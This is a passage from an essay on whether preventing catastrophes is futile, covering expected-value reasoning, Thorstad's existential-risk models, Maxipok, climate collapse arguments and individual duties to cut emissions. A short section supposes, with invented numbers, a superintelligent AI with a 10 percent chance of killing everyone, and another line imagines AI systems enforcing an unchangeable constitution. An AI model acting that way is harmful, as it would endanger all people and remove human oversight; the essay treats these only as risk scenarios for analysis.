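Greaves and her colleagues have another objection, which applies to a single choice. Suppose a storm is equally likely to turn east or west, and a village of 100 people will survive if it turns east and drown if it turns west. One plan leaves the village where it is and saves one person elsewhere. The other saves two people elsewhere but moves the village, so that its people survive if the storm turns west and drown if it turns east. The first plan gives equal chances of 101 survivors or one, and the second gives equal chances of 102 or two.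 The second plan offers better prospects, but it has a 50 percent chance of leaving 98 more people dead than if nobody had acted. Someone who is risk-averse about the difference she makes will therefore choose the first.

She might defend her choice by saying she does not want to cause the villagers' deaths, but that is a reason against doing harm, and it does not support a donor who worries only that her money will be wasted. According to Beckstead and Thomas, Greaves and her colleagues' objections extend to all timid views that evaluate the difference a person makes.

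### When the case depends on tiny chances

Some arguments for preventing catastrophe depend on remote possibilities. Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, examines the view that what we ought to do now depends mainly on effects in the far future. Even if humanity never leaves the Earth, it could last another 500 million years or so before the Sun makes the planet too hot for complex life. But it is difficult to have an effect that lasts. Someone who creates just institutions, for example, may make them much more likely to exist in 100 years but no more likely to exist in a million, because so much else will happen in between.

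Tarsney builds two models in which our influence fades over time. In one, humanity keeps settling other star systems, so the value at stake keeps growing. In the other, humanity stays on Earth and stops growing. He concludes that the case for putting the far future first looks robust for someone willing to maximise expected value even when that means relying on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. But on some plausible views of the world, the advantage of putting the far future first depends heavily on those tiny probabilities.

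A simplified version of the invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose a billion deaths would also damage civilisation, and preventing them would make each year better by the same amount for as long as the effect lasted. The effect would probably last about 1,000 years, but there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it would last 500 million. The average duration is then about 51,000 years, 98 percent of which comes from the 1 in 10,000 chance. Since the programme has only a 1 in 2,500 chance of preventing the deaths, almost all its value for the future depends on a chance of 1 in 25 million.

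A supporter who asks for a billion dollars does not need to appeal to the distant future, because saving 400,000 lives in the near future already justifies the cost. If she asks for $10 trillion, each of those lives costs $25 million, well above what the US Department of Transportation would pay to save a life. She then has to appeal to the distant future, and a government that refuses to act on odds of 1 in 25 million can turn her down without denying that the danger is real or that the programme might work.

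## What is gained if a catastrophe is only delayed or made less severe?

An appeal to the distant future faces another difficulty, unrelated to tiny probabilities. Even if the billion-dollar programme removes the danger, a pandemic, a nuclear war or something nobody has thought of can still destroy the civilisation it saved. People who think the world is very dangerous seem to have the best reason to make it safer, yet they also expect to lose whatever they save.

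The philosopher David Thorstad turned this objection into a calculation in *High risk, low reward*, using a simple model that he credits to Toby Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value, *v*. Every century also carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and nothing of value happens afterwards. Humanity has a chance of 1 − *r* of getting through this century, (1 − *r*)² of getting through the next as well, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

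*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

This comes to only four centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20 percent per century, and 499 if it is 0.2 percent.

Now suppose an effort cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks as they were. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Survival is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything after it, which adds up to *v*/*r*. So the gain is

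(*f* × *r*) × (*v*/*r*) = *f* × *v*

The risk cancels out. A pessimist has more danger to remove and less future to protect, and the two effects balance exactly.

| Effect of cutting this century's risk by a tenth | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 0.2% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the chance of surviving the century | 2 percentage points | 0.02 percentage points |
| Value of surviving it | 5*v* | 500*v* |
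| Gain | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

If the effort instead lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.005*v* when the risk is 20 percent and 0.5*v*, a hundred times as much, when the risk is 0.2 percent.

Thorstad argues against the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable, but he allows that it may still be worth doing. With eight billion people alive at any time, a century contains 800 billion years of life, so even 0.1*v* is 80 billion years. But an act that lowers this century's risk by a trillionth gains less than one year of one person's life, and Thorstad says that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

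*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows that the risk of extinction makes people impatient, because they may not be there to enjoy a later benefit. Having children protects a family line against the death of any one member, but not against everyone dying at once. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1 percent, a benefit due in 50 years keeps about 60 percent of its value. At 5 percent, it keeps less than 8 percent. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the greater the threat, the weaker the incentive to invest in avoiding it. This explains well why people who feel doomed neglect projects that take decades. It applies much less to an asteroid due next spring, because anyone who helps to deflect it benefits within months.

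### The time of perils

The usual reply to Thorstad's model is that the risk will not stay the same. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that humanity had gained the power to destroy itself before it had the wisdom to handle that power, and that a civilisation which survived this "time of perils" would be fairly safe afterwards.

If later centuries will be much safer, a high risk in this one is a strong reason to act. Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in every later one. Surviving this century is worth *v* plus 999*v*, or 1,000*v*. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds only 2 percentage points to the chance of survival, but 2 percent of 1,000*v* is 20*v*, which is 200 times the gain in the simple model.

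The reply holds only if the danger passes quickly and the later risk is very low. The table shows the gain from the same one-tenth cut in this century's risk when the 20 percent risk lasts longer.

| Centuries of 20% risk | Gain if the later risk is 1% | Gain if the later risk is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0*v* | 20.0*v* |
| 2 | 1.6*v* | 16.0*v* |
| 5 | 0.9*v* | 8.3*v* |
| 10 | 0.4*v* | 2.8*v* |
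| 50 | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 percent daily chance of dying. One faces it for a weekend and can then expect a long and happy life, so she should do a great deal to survive Saturday. The other faces it for a year, so she will almost certainly die whatever she does about today's risk, and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass quickly. People who expect humanity to grow wiser rarely explain how much wiser, or how soon. A more united world would care more about risks that all countries share, but several countries already contain at least 5 percent of the world's people. Merging all countries into one would therefore make extinction matter at most twenty times as much to whoever decides, and Thorstad thinks the risk has to fall much further than that could explain. Settling other planets would protect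 against asteroids and volcanoes, but would do little against an engineered disease that travels with the settlers. Ord puts the risk from asteroids and volcanoes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, out of a total risk of 1 in 6.

Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As a society gets richer, it values extra consumption less and survival more, so it moves workers and research into safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, the risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that in the model, the risk comes from consumption, whereas most pessimists blame new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Each country would also prefer that others pay for safety.

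Thorstad gives these reasons to doubt that the risk will fall, but he doesn't prove that it won't. He also leaves out the argument many of his opponents care about most, that advanced AI could bring the other dangers under control if people survive its arrival. His objections don't apply to this version of the time of perils, though anyone who holds it still has to defend it.

Even if she gives only a 1 in 10 chance to the most favourable case in the table and otherwise accepts the simple model, the average gain is about 2.1*v*, 21 times what the simple model gives. In an online exchange, Thorstad accepted that even a one in a million chance of a strong enough version would, on many assumptions, make the value astronomical again. He replied that this doubt could still take a few zeros off the value claimed by longtermists, who give priority to the far future, and that other doubts could take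 off more until none were left. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) disagrees in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, arguing that such doubts might divide the value by a hundred or so, which hardly matters if the future could hold 10^52 lives. That is true for someone who maximises expected value at any odds, but a government that refuses to act on a 1 in 25 million chance can refuse to act on this one too.

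### Other dangers and fewer people

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies the same reasoning to a published estimate. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 percent. In their most favourable case, they assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for another million years, and the cost came to 12.5 cents per year of life saved.

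Thorstad adds the *background risk*, the risk from all sources other than the one being reduced. If the total risk is 20 percent per century, humanity is very unlikely to last a million years even with no biological threats, and the cost rises to $50 per year of life. The estimate also assumed that the spending would lower the biological risk in every future century. If it lowers the risk only in this century, the cost is $250. The best global health charities spend about $100 per year of life.

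So a donor might reasonably prefer bed nets. But many governments will pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life, so $250 is cheap for them. In the least favourable case Thorstad considers, with a far smaller biological risk, the cost is about $3 million, which no government would pay. Estimates of the biological risk therefore matter at least as much here as the background risk does.

Falling birth rates are another reason for doubt. Writers who imagine trillions of future people usually base that number on how many the Earth could support, but birth rates are below replacement level in most rich countries and falling elsewhere. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, whose projections Thorstad cites, calculate that if the world settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Preventing extinction would then protect far fewer lives than longtermists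 suppose. These projections run for centuries, and nobody can know how many children people will want in 2400. But even if they are right, protecting 20 billion lives is worth a great deal of effort.

### What is a delay worth?

If people could remove all risk for the next *N* centuries but none afterwards, the gain in Thorstad's model would be exactly *N* × *v*, the value of *N* extra centuries. That seems disappointing only when compared with the hope of an endless future.

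Suppose a catastrophe is certain to kill a billion people, but spending a billion dollars would delay it by ten years. That would add ten billion years of life at ten cents each, a thousand times better value than the best global health charities offer. Even if the plan had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, it would match them. Anyone who calls the delay futile because the people die anyway would have to say the same about life-saving medicine, which also only postpones death.

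Delay also gives people time to look for a remedy. If each year brings a 2 percent chance of finding one, the chance of finding it within ten years is about 18 percent (1 − 0.98^10), and a ten-year delay saves about 180 million people in expectation. If people can keep delaying the catastrophe, they may never have to face it. It is therefore hard to be confident both that we can delay a catastrophe and that we can't stop it.

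A delay is worth less if nobody uses the extra years, and it can also make the danger worse. Fire crews who put out every small forest fire allow dead wood to build up, so the fire that finally escapes them burns hotter. A war that diplomats put off for twenty years may be fought with larger arsenals. A delay longer than a lifetime also changes who suffers, because everyone now at risk lives out a normal life and people not yet born face the catastrophe instead. This adds years of life but may not reduce the number of people who die in terror.

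Waiting also means living longer with other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) examines whether the total risk over time would be lower if superintelligent AI arrived early or late. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a system built today would have a 10 percent chance of killing everyone but would otherwise end all other risks, which amount to 0.2 percent a year. Over a twenty-year delay, those other risks would add up to about 4 percent. Judged by survival alone, the delay would be worthwhile only if researchers used it to bring the 10 percent below about 6.3 percent. Someone who thinks the technology would not end the other risks has much less reason to hurry.

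### Catastrophes by degrees

Climate change has no single moment at which prevention fails. The 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), *The Physical Science Basis*, compared how often people can expect a spell of heat so extreme that it used to come once in fifty years:

| Warming since the late nineteenth century | Expected frequency |
|---|---|
| 1°C | About every 10 years |
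| 1.5°C | About every 6 years |
| 2°C | About every 3½ years |
| 4°C | Almost 4 years in every 5 |

The United Nations Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projects that warming will pass 1.5°C, very likely within a decade. It also projects that warming will reach 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, but 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments keep their pledges, which is up to half a degree less. Someone who treats 1.5°C as the line between success and failure could overlook this difference and conclude that further action is futile.

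In *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021), Daniel Bressler estimated how many people different amounts of warming might kill. He projected 83 million additional deaths from heat over the century if warming reaches 4.1°C by 2100, and 9 million if it reaches 2.4°C. Each 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 would cause about one death. His range is very wide, and at its lower end emissions save lives because fewer people die of cold. He also left out deaths from floods, crop failures and wars. The central estimate is therefore rough, but it illustrates how cutting emissions can save lives whether or not the world meets any target.

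Some harms grow unevenly as the planet warms. In 2018 the IPCC expected 70 to 90 percent of warm-water coral reefs to disappear at 1.5°C of warming and more than 99 percent at 2°C. Holding warming to 2.5°C instead of 3°C would therefore do almost nothing for the reefs. Cutting emissions to save coral may soon be futile, but that would not show that cutting them to prevent heat deaths in Delhi is futile too.

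### Surviving and recovering

A nuclear war can kill far more people through hunger than through blast and radiation, because smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues modelled the effect on food in 2022, in the journal *Nature Food*:

| War | Smoke in the upper atmosphere | People without food two years later |
|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small warheads | 5 million tonnes | 255 million |
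| India and Pakistan, 500 larger warheads | 47 million tonnes | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia | 150 million tonnes | 5.3 billion |

A treaty that failed to prevent nuclear war but left both sides with smaller arsenals could save billions of lives. However, researchers disagree about how much smoke such a war would put into the upper atmosphere. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan in 2018 and found that much less smoke would rise high enough to last than earlier studies had estimated.

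The death toll also depends on what people have prepared. Assuming that countries would stop trading food, Xia and her colleagues found that people could make up much of the loss after the smallest war by eating crops now fed to animals, but that this would help little after the largest. *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War* (Jehn et al., 2024) proposes another source. Its model suggests that farms in tropical waters could grow the equivalent of 45 percent of humanity's food needs within 9 to 14 months, though much of it would go to animal feed and fuel because people can eat only so much seaweed. Nobody has tried this on anything like that scale, and building the farms would take rope, ships and working ports soon after a nuclear war. But if better preparation fed even one in twenty of the 5.3 billion, it would save about 265 million people, even if it did nothing to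 prevent the war.

Survivors may also matter because of the people who could descend from them. Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with one that kills everyone, and held that the second would be many times worse because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. If he is right, the value of food stores that kept the last 1 percent alive would go far beyond the survivors' own lives. How far depends on how long their descendants could expect to last, so Thorstad's argument applies here too. Thorstad notes that if the whole future holds only 20 or 30 billion people, large wars and famines may reduce the number of future lives by a hundredth to a tenth as much as extinction would. On that view, there is more reason to limit ordinary disasters and less reason to treat extinction as a separate kind of problem.

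### Futures that are neither saved nor lost

Nick Bostrom has suggested a rule of thumb, called Maxipok, that people who want to do the most good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against this rule in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026).

They imagine that small terrorist groups can make weapons capable of killing everyone. A strong world government would lower this century's risk of extinction from 1 percent to zero, but its authoritarian control would be permanent and would make the future 5 percent worse. If the future is otherwise worth 100, its expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it, yet following Maxipok would still mean choosing the government.

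MacAskill and Assadi split the value of an action into two parts. Write *P* for the chance of avoiding catastrophe and *K* for the value of the future if people avoid it, with a small *b* for what happens without the action and a small *x* for what happens with it:

gain = (*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b)

In the example, the government gains 1 by preventing extinction and loses 5 by making the future worse.

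Maxipok would be sound if almost all possible futures were either close to the best or close to worthless, because there would be little to gain by improving the few in between. MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons to think futures are divided this way. The first is that any decent civilisation might drift towards the best way of living. They answer that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care. The second is that there might be an upper limit to how good things can get, which most surviving civilisations would reach. They reply that there is no such limit to how bad things can get, so futures that contain great suffering would still differ enormously in value. The third is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than any other, which they consider an open question. Even if it were, different groups might divide up the resources, and the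 future could be 10 or 60 percent as good as possible depending on who controlled what.

None of this matters unless present choices have lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi think that some set of values or institutions becoming permanent this century is at least as likely as extinction, perhaps because AI systems enforce a constitution that nobody can later change. They recommend trying to improve decisions that could have permanent effects, and also postponing them to allow more time for thought. The claim that institutions could become permanent is the weakest part of their case, because nobody has seen one last a million years.

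Readers raised other objections in the comments on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper. One pointed out that Bostrom offered only a rule of thumb, so one case where it fails does not refute it. The same reader suggested that most of the ways a civilisation could get permanently stuck would destroy more than 90 percent of its value, so they already count as existential catastrophes. Another thought Maxipok much easier for rival governments to agree on, because the United States and China can both promise not to end the world without agreeing on what kind of world they want.

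The argument applies to someone who expects the worst only if she is not certain of it. Under the formula, if she thinks an existential catastrophe is 90 percent likely, making the surviving futures a tenth better is worth exactly as much as lowering that probability to 89 percent. But if she is certain of the catastrophe, *P* is zero and the improvement is worth nothing, because it would benefit only people in futures she thinks cannot happen.

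### Planning for collapse

Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability leadership at the University of Cumbria, wrote in 2018 that climate change would inevitably cause society to collapse soon. By collapse he meant an uneven ending of people's normal means of "sustenance, shelter, security, pleasure, identity and meaning". He also thought catastrophe was probable and human extinction possible. An academic journal asked for major revisions to the paper, *Deep Adaptation*, but he declined and published it through his university. It became one of the most widely read papers on climate change.

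He thought people could still act. He asked what they most want to keep and how they could keep it. He asked what they should give up to avoid making matters worse, such as houses on vulnerable coasts and industrial plants that would be dangerous if abandoned. He also asked which older ways of living they could bring back, such as eating what is in season. Later he added the question of whom and what they should make peace with. In his view, most people working on sustainability assumed they could still avert disaster, so nobody was preparing for it.

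The climate scientist Michael Mann said there was no credible evidence that collapse was inevitable and near. In *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation* (2020), Thomas Nicholas, Galen Hall and Colleen Schmidt argued that Bendell relied on outlying claims about Arctic ice and methane, and that he inferred the collapse of society from dangerous warming with hardly any evidence about how societies break down. The same fear about methane led McKinnon to suppose that the world might be locked into a huge release.

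Their political objection was that people who believe collapse is certain will stop fighting for emission cuts, and that this suits the companies responsible for the emissions. They also worried about the people who would suffer most. A family in northern Europe can plant a vegetable garden and get to know its neighbours, but for someone living in a river delta in Bangladesh, that is no substitute for emission cuts.

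In a revised version published the same year, Bendell wrote that his paper did not prove collapse was inevitable, though he still expected it. In December 2020 he joined several hundred scholars in a public letter urging governments to discuss the danger of collapse, partly because preparing for it might make it less likely, slower and less severe. In his 2023 book *Breaking Together*, he argued that collapse had already begun. That claim is hard to test, because a slow, uneven decline can look much like ordinary trouble.

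The critics are right about the science, but most of Bendell's proposals make sense even if collapse is not inevitable, as he claimed it was. If there is a 5 percent chance that a region's food supply will fail within thirty years, its government has good reason to store grain and to find out which chemical plants would leak if their staff stopped coming to work. If collapse were certain, the case for those measures would be stronger and the case for cutting emissions weaker. A mistaken belief in collapse is so harmful only because it discourages people from cutting emissions. With warming of 2.5°C instead of 4°C, there is less to adapt to, and more of the adaptation will work.

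## What if the catastrophe can be stopped, but not by me?

Whether the world warms by 2.5°C or 4°C depends on billions of people and their governments. If one family sells its car, nobody will ever be able to identify a heatwave that was milder as a result. A person can therefore believe that humanity can prevent a catastrophe and still see no reason to do her part.

Budolfson, in *Collective Action, Climate Change, and the Ethical Significance of Futility*, imagines an asteroid that people can destroy only if everyone gathers in Kansas and fires ray guns at it in unison. If it is clear that far too few will come, he says, you have no duty to spend your last days on the trip. He thinks you may stay at home even if each shot would delay the impact by a thousandth of a second and people caused the danger themselves by knocking the asteroid off course while mining it.

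One shot would give everyone on Earth another thousandth of a second of life. For eight billion people this comes to eight million seconds, or about 93 days, in return for a week of travel. Anyone who agrees with Budolfson has to deny that tiny benefits to a huge number of people add up like this. *Consequentialism and Climate Change* (Cecchinato, 2023) describes a case of Tim Scanlon's that supports the denial. Jones is trapped in a television station, suffering painful electric shocks, and rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching. His case gives less support to the denial in the Kansas example, where nobody is in agony and both sides of the comparison are stretches of ordinary life. Nobody can do anything with a thousandth of a second, but a million shots would give each person almost 17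 more minutes, which is long enough for a last phone call.

Budolfson concludes only that you have no *duty* to go. His principle is that you need not make a sacrifice if you know that no significant reason supports it, whether from people's welfare or from other moral considerations such as rights. The principle does not excuse a thief who knows that someone else would have stolen the same bicycle, because the owner's rights still count.

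### The Sunday drive

Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, surveyed the moral principles that might oblige individuals to cut their emissions and concluded that none of them does. His example is taking a gas guzzler out for fun on a Sunday. The drive is not necessary for global warming, because the climate will change even if he stays at home, and it is not sufficient, because it would not change the climate unless many other people also emitted greenhouse gases.

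A test that blames people only if their act was necessary or sufficient for the harm excuses too much. If five people push a stranger's car over a cliff and any three could have done it, no single push was necessary or sufficient, yet all five wrecked the car. Sinnott-Armstrong's better point is that his drive leaves nobody noticeably worse off. In *Is It All For Nothing?*, Freiman (2023) adapts one of his comparisons: a thimbleful of water adds to a flood, but the town would be just as badly off without it.

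Sinnott-Armstrong argues that a duty to leave the car at home can't rest on setting a good example. He describes David, whom nobody likes and so nobody copies. If the rest of us have the duty, David has it too, so it can't depend on influence. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks the duty to act belongs to governments. He compares this to a dangerous bridge, which is the government's job to repair. If the government fails to, a citizen need not spend her weekends repairing it. Cecchinato answers that if the citizens could make the bridge safe by filling one crack each, they may well have a duty to do so once it is clear that the government won't.

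According to *It's Not My Fault*, a College of Charleston teaching outline of his essay, Sinnott-Armstrong grants that it is morally better not to drive wastefully and that people who refrain deserve praise. In *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018) likewise claim only that morality does not require people to give up reasonable emissions made for enjoyment. The argument from futility depends on the much stronger claim that there is no reason to refrain.

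The philosopher Avram Hiller argues that the drive does real harm. He starts from John Nolt's estimate that an average American's lifetime emissions seriously harm at least one person. A 25-mile drive produces about a quarter of a day's emissions, so Hiller compares it to ruining someone's afternoon. Cecchinato objects that this figure comes from dividing the total harm among everyone who contributes, and a person's share of a total may differ from what she adds to it. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, gives an example based on Parfit's work, in which five people save 25 lives although four would have been enough. If we credit each with five lives, the fifth rescuer seems to do more good by staying than by leaving to save one person elsewhere, even though she adds nothing by staying.

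Researchers have, however, estimated the harm from an extra tonne of carbon dioxide. Bressler, for example, estimates one death per 4,434 tonnes. A 25-mile drive in a gas guzzler emits about 14 kilograms, so about 314,000 such drives would cause one death. If that death takes 20 years from someone's life, each drive takes away about half an hour on average. That is much less than a ruined afternoon, but the drive is not harmless if Bressler's rough central estimate is right.

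### One chance in *n*

That half hour is an average. Perhaps most drives shorten nobody's life and one in several hundred thousand kills someone. Kagan explains how such cases work with a butcher who doesn't notice each chicken he sells but orders another crate of 25 whenever he has sold 25. Twenty-four customers out of 25 have no effect on how many chickens the farm raises, and one triggers an order for 25 more. A customer who doesn't know her place in the sequence has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 birds to suffer:

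(1/25) × 25 = 1

In expectation, she does as much harm as if the butcher had ordered one chicken specially for her.

More generally, suppose *n* people act in the same way, the benefits of their acts add up to *g*, and one of the acts triggers a harm of size *B*. Each act brings a benefit of *g*/*n* and an expected harm of *B*/*n*. If *B* is greater than *g*, the expected harm of each act exceeds its benefit. Kagan credits his paper to the third chapter of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where Parfit counts ignoring small chances as one of five mistakes in "moral mathematics".

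Budolfson objects that we should count a person's marginal effect, the difference she herself makes, and that slack in real systems can make this much smaller than the average effect. Shops throw away unsold meat, wholesalers keep stock and farms plan from rough forecasts. If only one purchase in 2,500 changed an order, and changed it by 25 birds, the expected harm of a purchase would be a hundredth of a chicken.

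That can't be true of every purchase, though. If a million fewer sales would eventually mean a million fewer chickens, the effects of those purchases, taken one after another, have to add up to a million chickens. If most purchases have less than the average effect, others must have more. Slack therefore lowers a customer's expected effect only if she has reason to think she isn't near a point where the system responds.

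The same question arises for the million donors to the invented programme, whose equal shares came to 0.4 of a life each. But suppose the programme needs the full $1 billion and each donor loses her $1,000 if the appeal falls short.

| What a donor knows about the others | Chance that her gift is decisive | Lives she saves in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 999,999 will give | Certain | 400,000 |
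| Any number up to two million is equally likely | About 1 in 2 million | 0.2 |
| No more than half a million will give | Zero | 0 |

If every number is equally likely, her donation to the appeal saves one life per $5,000 on average, the same as a donation to the malaria charity. If she knows the appeal will raise at most half the sum, she should give to the charity instead, for the same reason Budolfson would let you stay away from Kansas.

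It is harder to find such slack in the atmosphere. Warming is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, so an extra tonne adds about as much warming whoever emits it. Budolfson, quoted by Freiman, says that a person's emissions are about as likely to cause a climatic catastrophe as putting a boat in the ocean or boiling water for tea every day. The comparison is doubtful, because a kettle's heat soon escapes, while carbon dioxide from petrol traps heat for centuries. Budolfson also argues that as long as greenhouse gas levels are rising, someone else would cross any tipping point that you did not. That may be true of tipping points, but not of heat deaths, which increase gradually.

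Cecchinato reports a more general criticism of Kagan by Julia Nefsky, that nothing guarantees the harm is always large enough to make up for the small chance of triggering it. When it isn't, an expected-value calculation could even justify emitting freely. So Kagan's reply gives a way to work out whether one person's act is worthwhile, and the answer depends on the figures in each case.

### McKinnon against personal despair

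McKinnon identifies two "grounding judgements" that lead people to despair of doing anything about climate change. The first, about efficacy, is that whatever I might do will make no difference. The second, about ability, is that I am unable to make any difference. A person can reject the first and still accept the second, as when a smoker agrees that giving up would lengthen her life but believes she can't do it.

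Against the claim about efficacy, McKinnon offers a version of the sorites paradox, the ancient puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so it seems that someone could remove the grains one by one and still have a heap when only one was left. Her version goes like this:

1. Turning up my thermostat today does not contribute to climate change.
2. So neither did turning it up yesterday, or on any earlier day.
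3. What is true of my thermostat is true of everyone's.
4. What is true of thermostats is true of every other kind of individual act.
5. So no individual act has ever contributed to climate change.
6. But people caused climate change, so some individual acts must have contributed.

Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other, so McKinnon concludes that we should give up line 1. A pessimist could instead reject line 6 and say that people caused climate change together, although no single act made a difference. McKinnon herself raises another objection, which is that well-informed people accept that their emissions add to the total and deny only that the addition makes anything perceptibly worse.

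McKinnon answers with an example from Kagan. A thousand people each control one switch on a torture machine, and each switch raises the current by too little for the victim to notice. He feels nothing when all the switches are off, but is in agony when all are on. Kagan argues that such a case is impossible. If we asked the victim after each switch whether he was in pain, his answer would have to change at some point, so at least one switch must make a difference he can feel. McKinnon infers that at least one emission must have made the climate perceptibly worse, and that mine might do so too.

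Nefsky objects that Kagan relies either on questionable assumptions about how accurately people report their experiences, or on a sharp boundary for a vague word like "pain". The victim might first say yes at the 400th switch on Monday and the 430th on Tuesday, without feeling a jump on either day. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong think that dangerous climate change is an emergent effect of very large quantities of gas, much as oil is slimy although no single molecule of it is. But every extra tonne of carbon dioxide makes a heatwave a little hotter, so its temperature is not emergent in this way.

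Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, shows how people can do serious harm through losses too small to notice. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit steals one bowl, he leaves one villager hungry. If each takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice any one bandit's theft, yet all the bowls end up empty. Under Glover's principle of divisibility, each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the harm, even if nobody could detect it. This avoids the problem of the superfluous fifth rescuer, because each bandit does take a hundred beans.

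Even if Kagan is right about the switches, his argument isn't enough to support McKinnon's case against despair. She uses "despair" to cover both the belief that success is impossible and the belief that it is extremely unlikely. Her argument shows at most that my emissions *could* make a difference, and someone who thinks this extremely unlikely can accept that. To answer that person, she would have to add that the harm is large enough to make a small chance matter, and her case would then rest on figures like Bressler's rather than on the paradox she wanted to use.

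Her case against the claim about ability is stronger. She borrows David Estlund's definition, under which you can do something if trying without giving up would tend to succeed. Someone who can't bring herself to stop flying may therefore still be able to stop. Appealing to human nature doesn't change this. Estlund imagines Bill asking whether he may go on being selfish because he can't motivate himself to change. If he may not, neither may anyone else with the same excuse, even if that includes the whole human race.

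This argument addresses only unwillingness, but some people face outside obstacles. A nurse who works nights in a town without buses, for example, can't get to the hospital without her car, however hard she tries. McKinnon also accepts that nobody can stop climate change alone, and that anyone who hopes to should give up that hope.

### Helping, taking part and being fair

Nefsky argues that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Suppose the river town needs 10,000 sandbags to save its levee and the residents fill 12,000. The levee would have held without any one of those bags, but it would be odd to tell the residents that none of them helped. On Nefsky's view, an act can help as long as it isn't superfluous. When the levee might still fail for lack of sandbags, filling one is a way of helping to save it.

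This gives people a reason to act if they are unsure whether enough others will join in, but not if they know that far too few will come to Kansas, since nothing they do there could help destroy the asteroid. It also leaves open how strong the reason is. A volunteer who could instead spend the afternoon driving an elderly neighbour to safety needs to know which would do more good. Cecchinato doubts that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can accept Nefsky's view, because they value helping only for the good it does.

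In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz holds people accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, even if their own contribution changed nothing. He discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that the city would have burned without any one of them. His account fits bomber crews better than people out for a Sunday drive, who share no plan and may well wish that global warming would stop. Because it concerns taking part in harm, it can give people a reason to leave a group that is bringing about a catastrophe, but not to join an effort to stop an asteroid, which no group caused.

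Elizabeth Cripps, in *Climate Change and the Moral Agent* (2013), argues that people who together cause serious and avoidable harm share a duty to organise themselves to stop it. Until they do, she thinks, a person's main task is to promote collective action, not to live as though everyone had already agreed on it. On her account, the Sunday driver has more to do than on Kutz's, but one person's efforts to promote collective action may also have no effect.

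Fairness is another reason to contribute. A person who enjoys clean air but makes none of the sacrifices her neighbours made for it treats them unfairly, even if the air is no worse. According to Pomona College's course notes on Glover (2019), someone worried about fairness thinks that being unfair is bad whether or not it burdens anyone. Budolfson limits this reason by distinguishing free-riders, who refuse to cooperate when almost everyone else does, from people who refuse to be suckers when hardly anyone else cooperates. Fairness is therefore a strong reason to act when many people are already working to prevent a catastrophe, but a much weaker one when few are, which is when action is most likely to look futile.

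### Is politics any better?

Sinnott-Armstrong and Budolfson both recommend political action instead of private restraint. Budolfson imagines a stampede that is killing people. Anyone who stops running will die, but everyone has a button, and if more than half of them press theirs, the whole crowd falls harmlessly asleep. He thinks you should press the button and keep running. He suggests that people may likewise go on driving but ought to support laws that would cut emissions.

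Freiman replies that if the futility objection excuses the driver, it also excuses the citizen who stays away from politics. The chance of casting the deciding vote in an American presidential election is about 1 in 60 million, and a protest usually achieves as much without any one marcher. Voting well also takes hours if not days, because the voter has to find out what the candidates propose and whether it would work, and correct her own political bias. Freiman doubts that you would have a duty to spend your Saturday pressing the button for a 1 in 60 million chance of stopping the stampede. He takes no position on whether the futility objection succeeds.

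His comparison leaves out how much a decisive vote would change. Suppose that one candidate's policies would cut emissions by a billion tonnes over four years, or about 5 percent of what the United States emits in that time:

1,000,000,000 tonnes / 60,000,000 ≈ 17 tonnes

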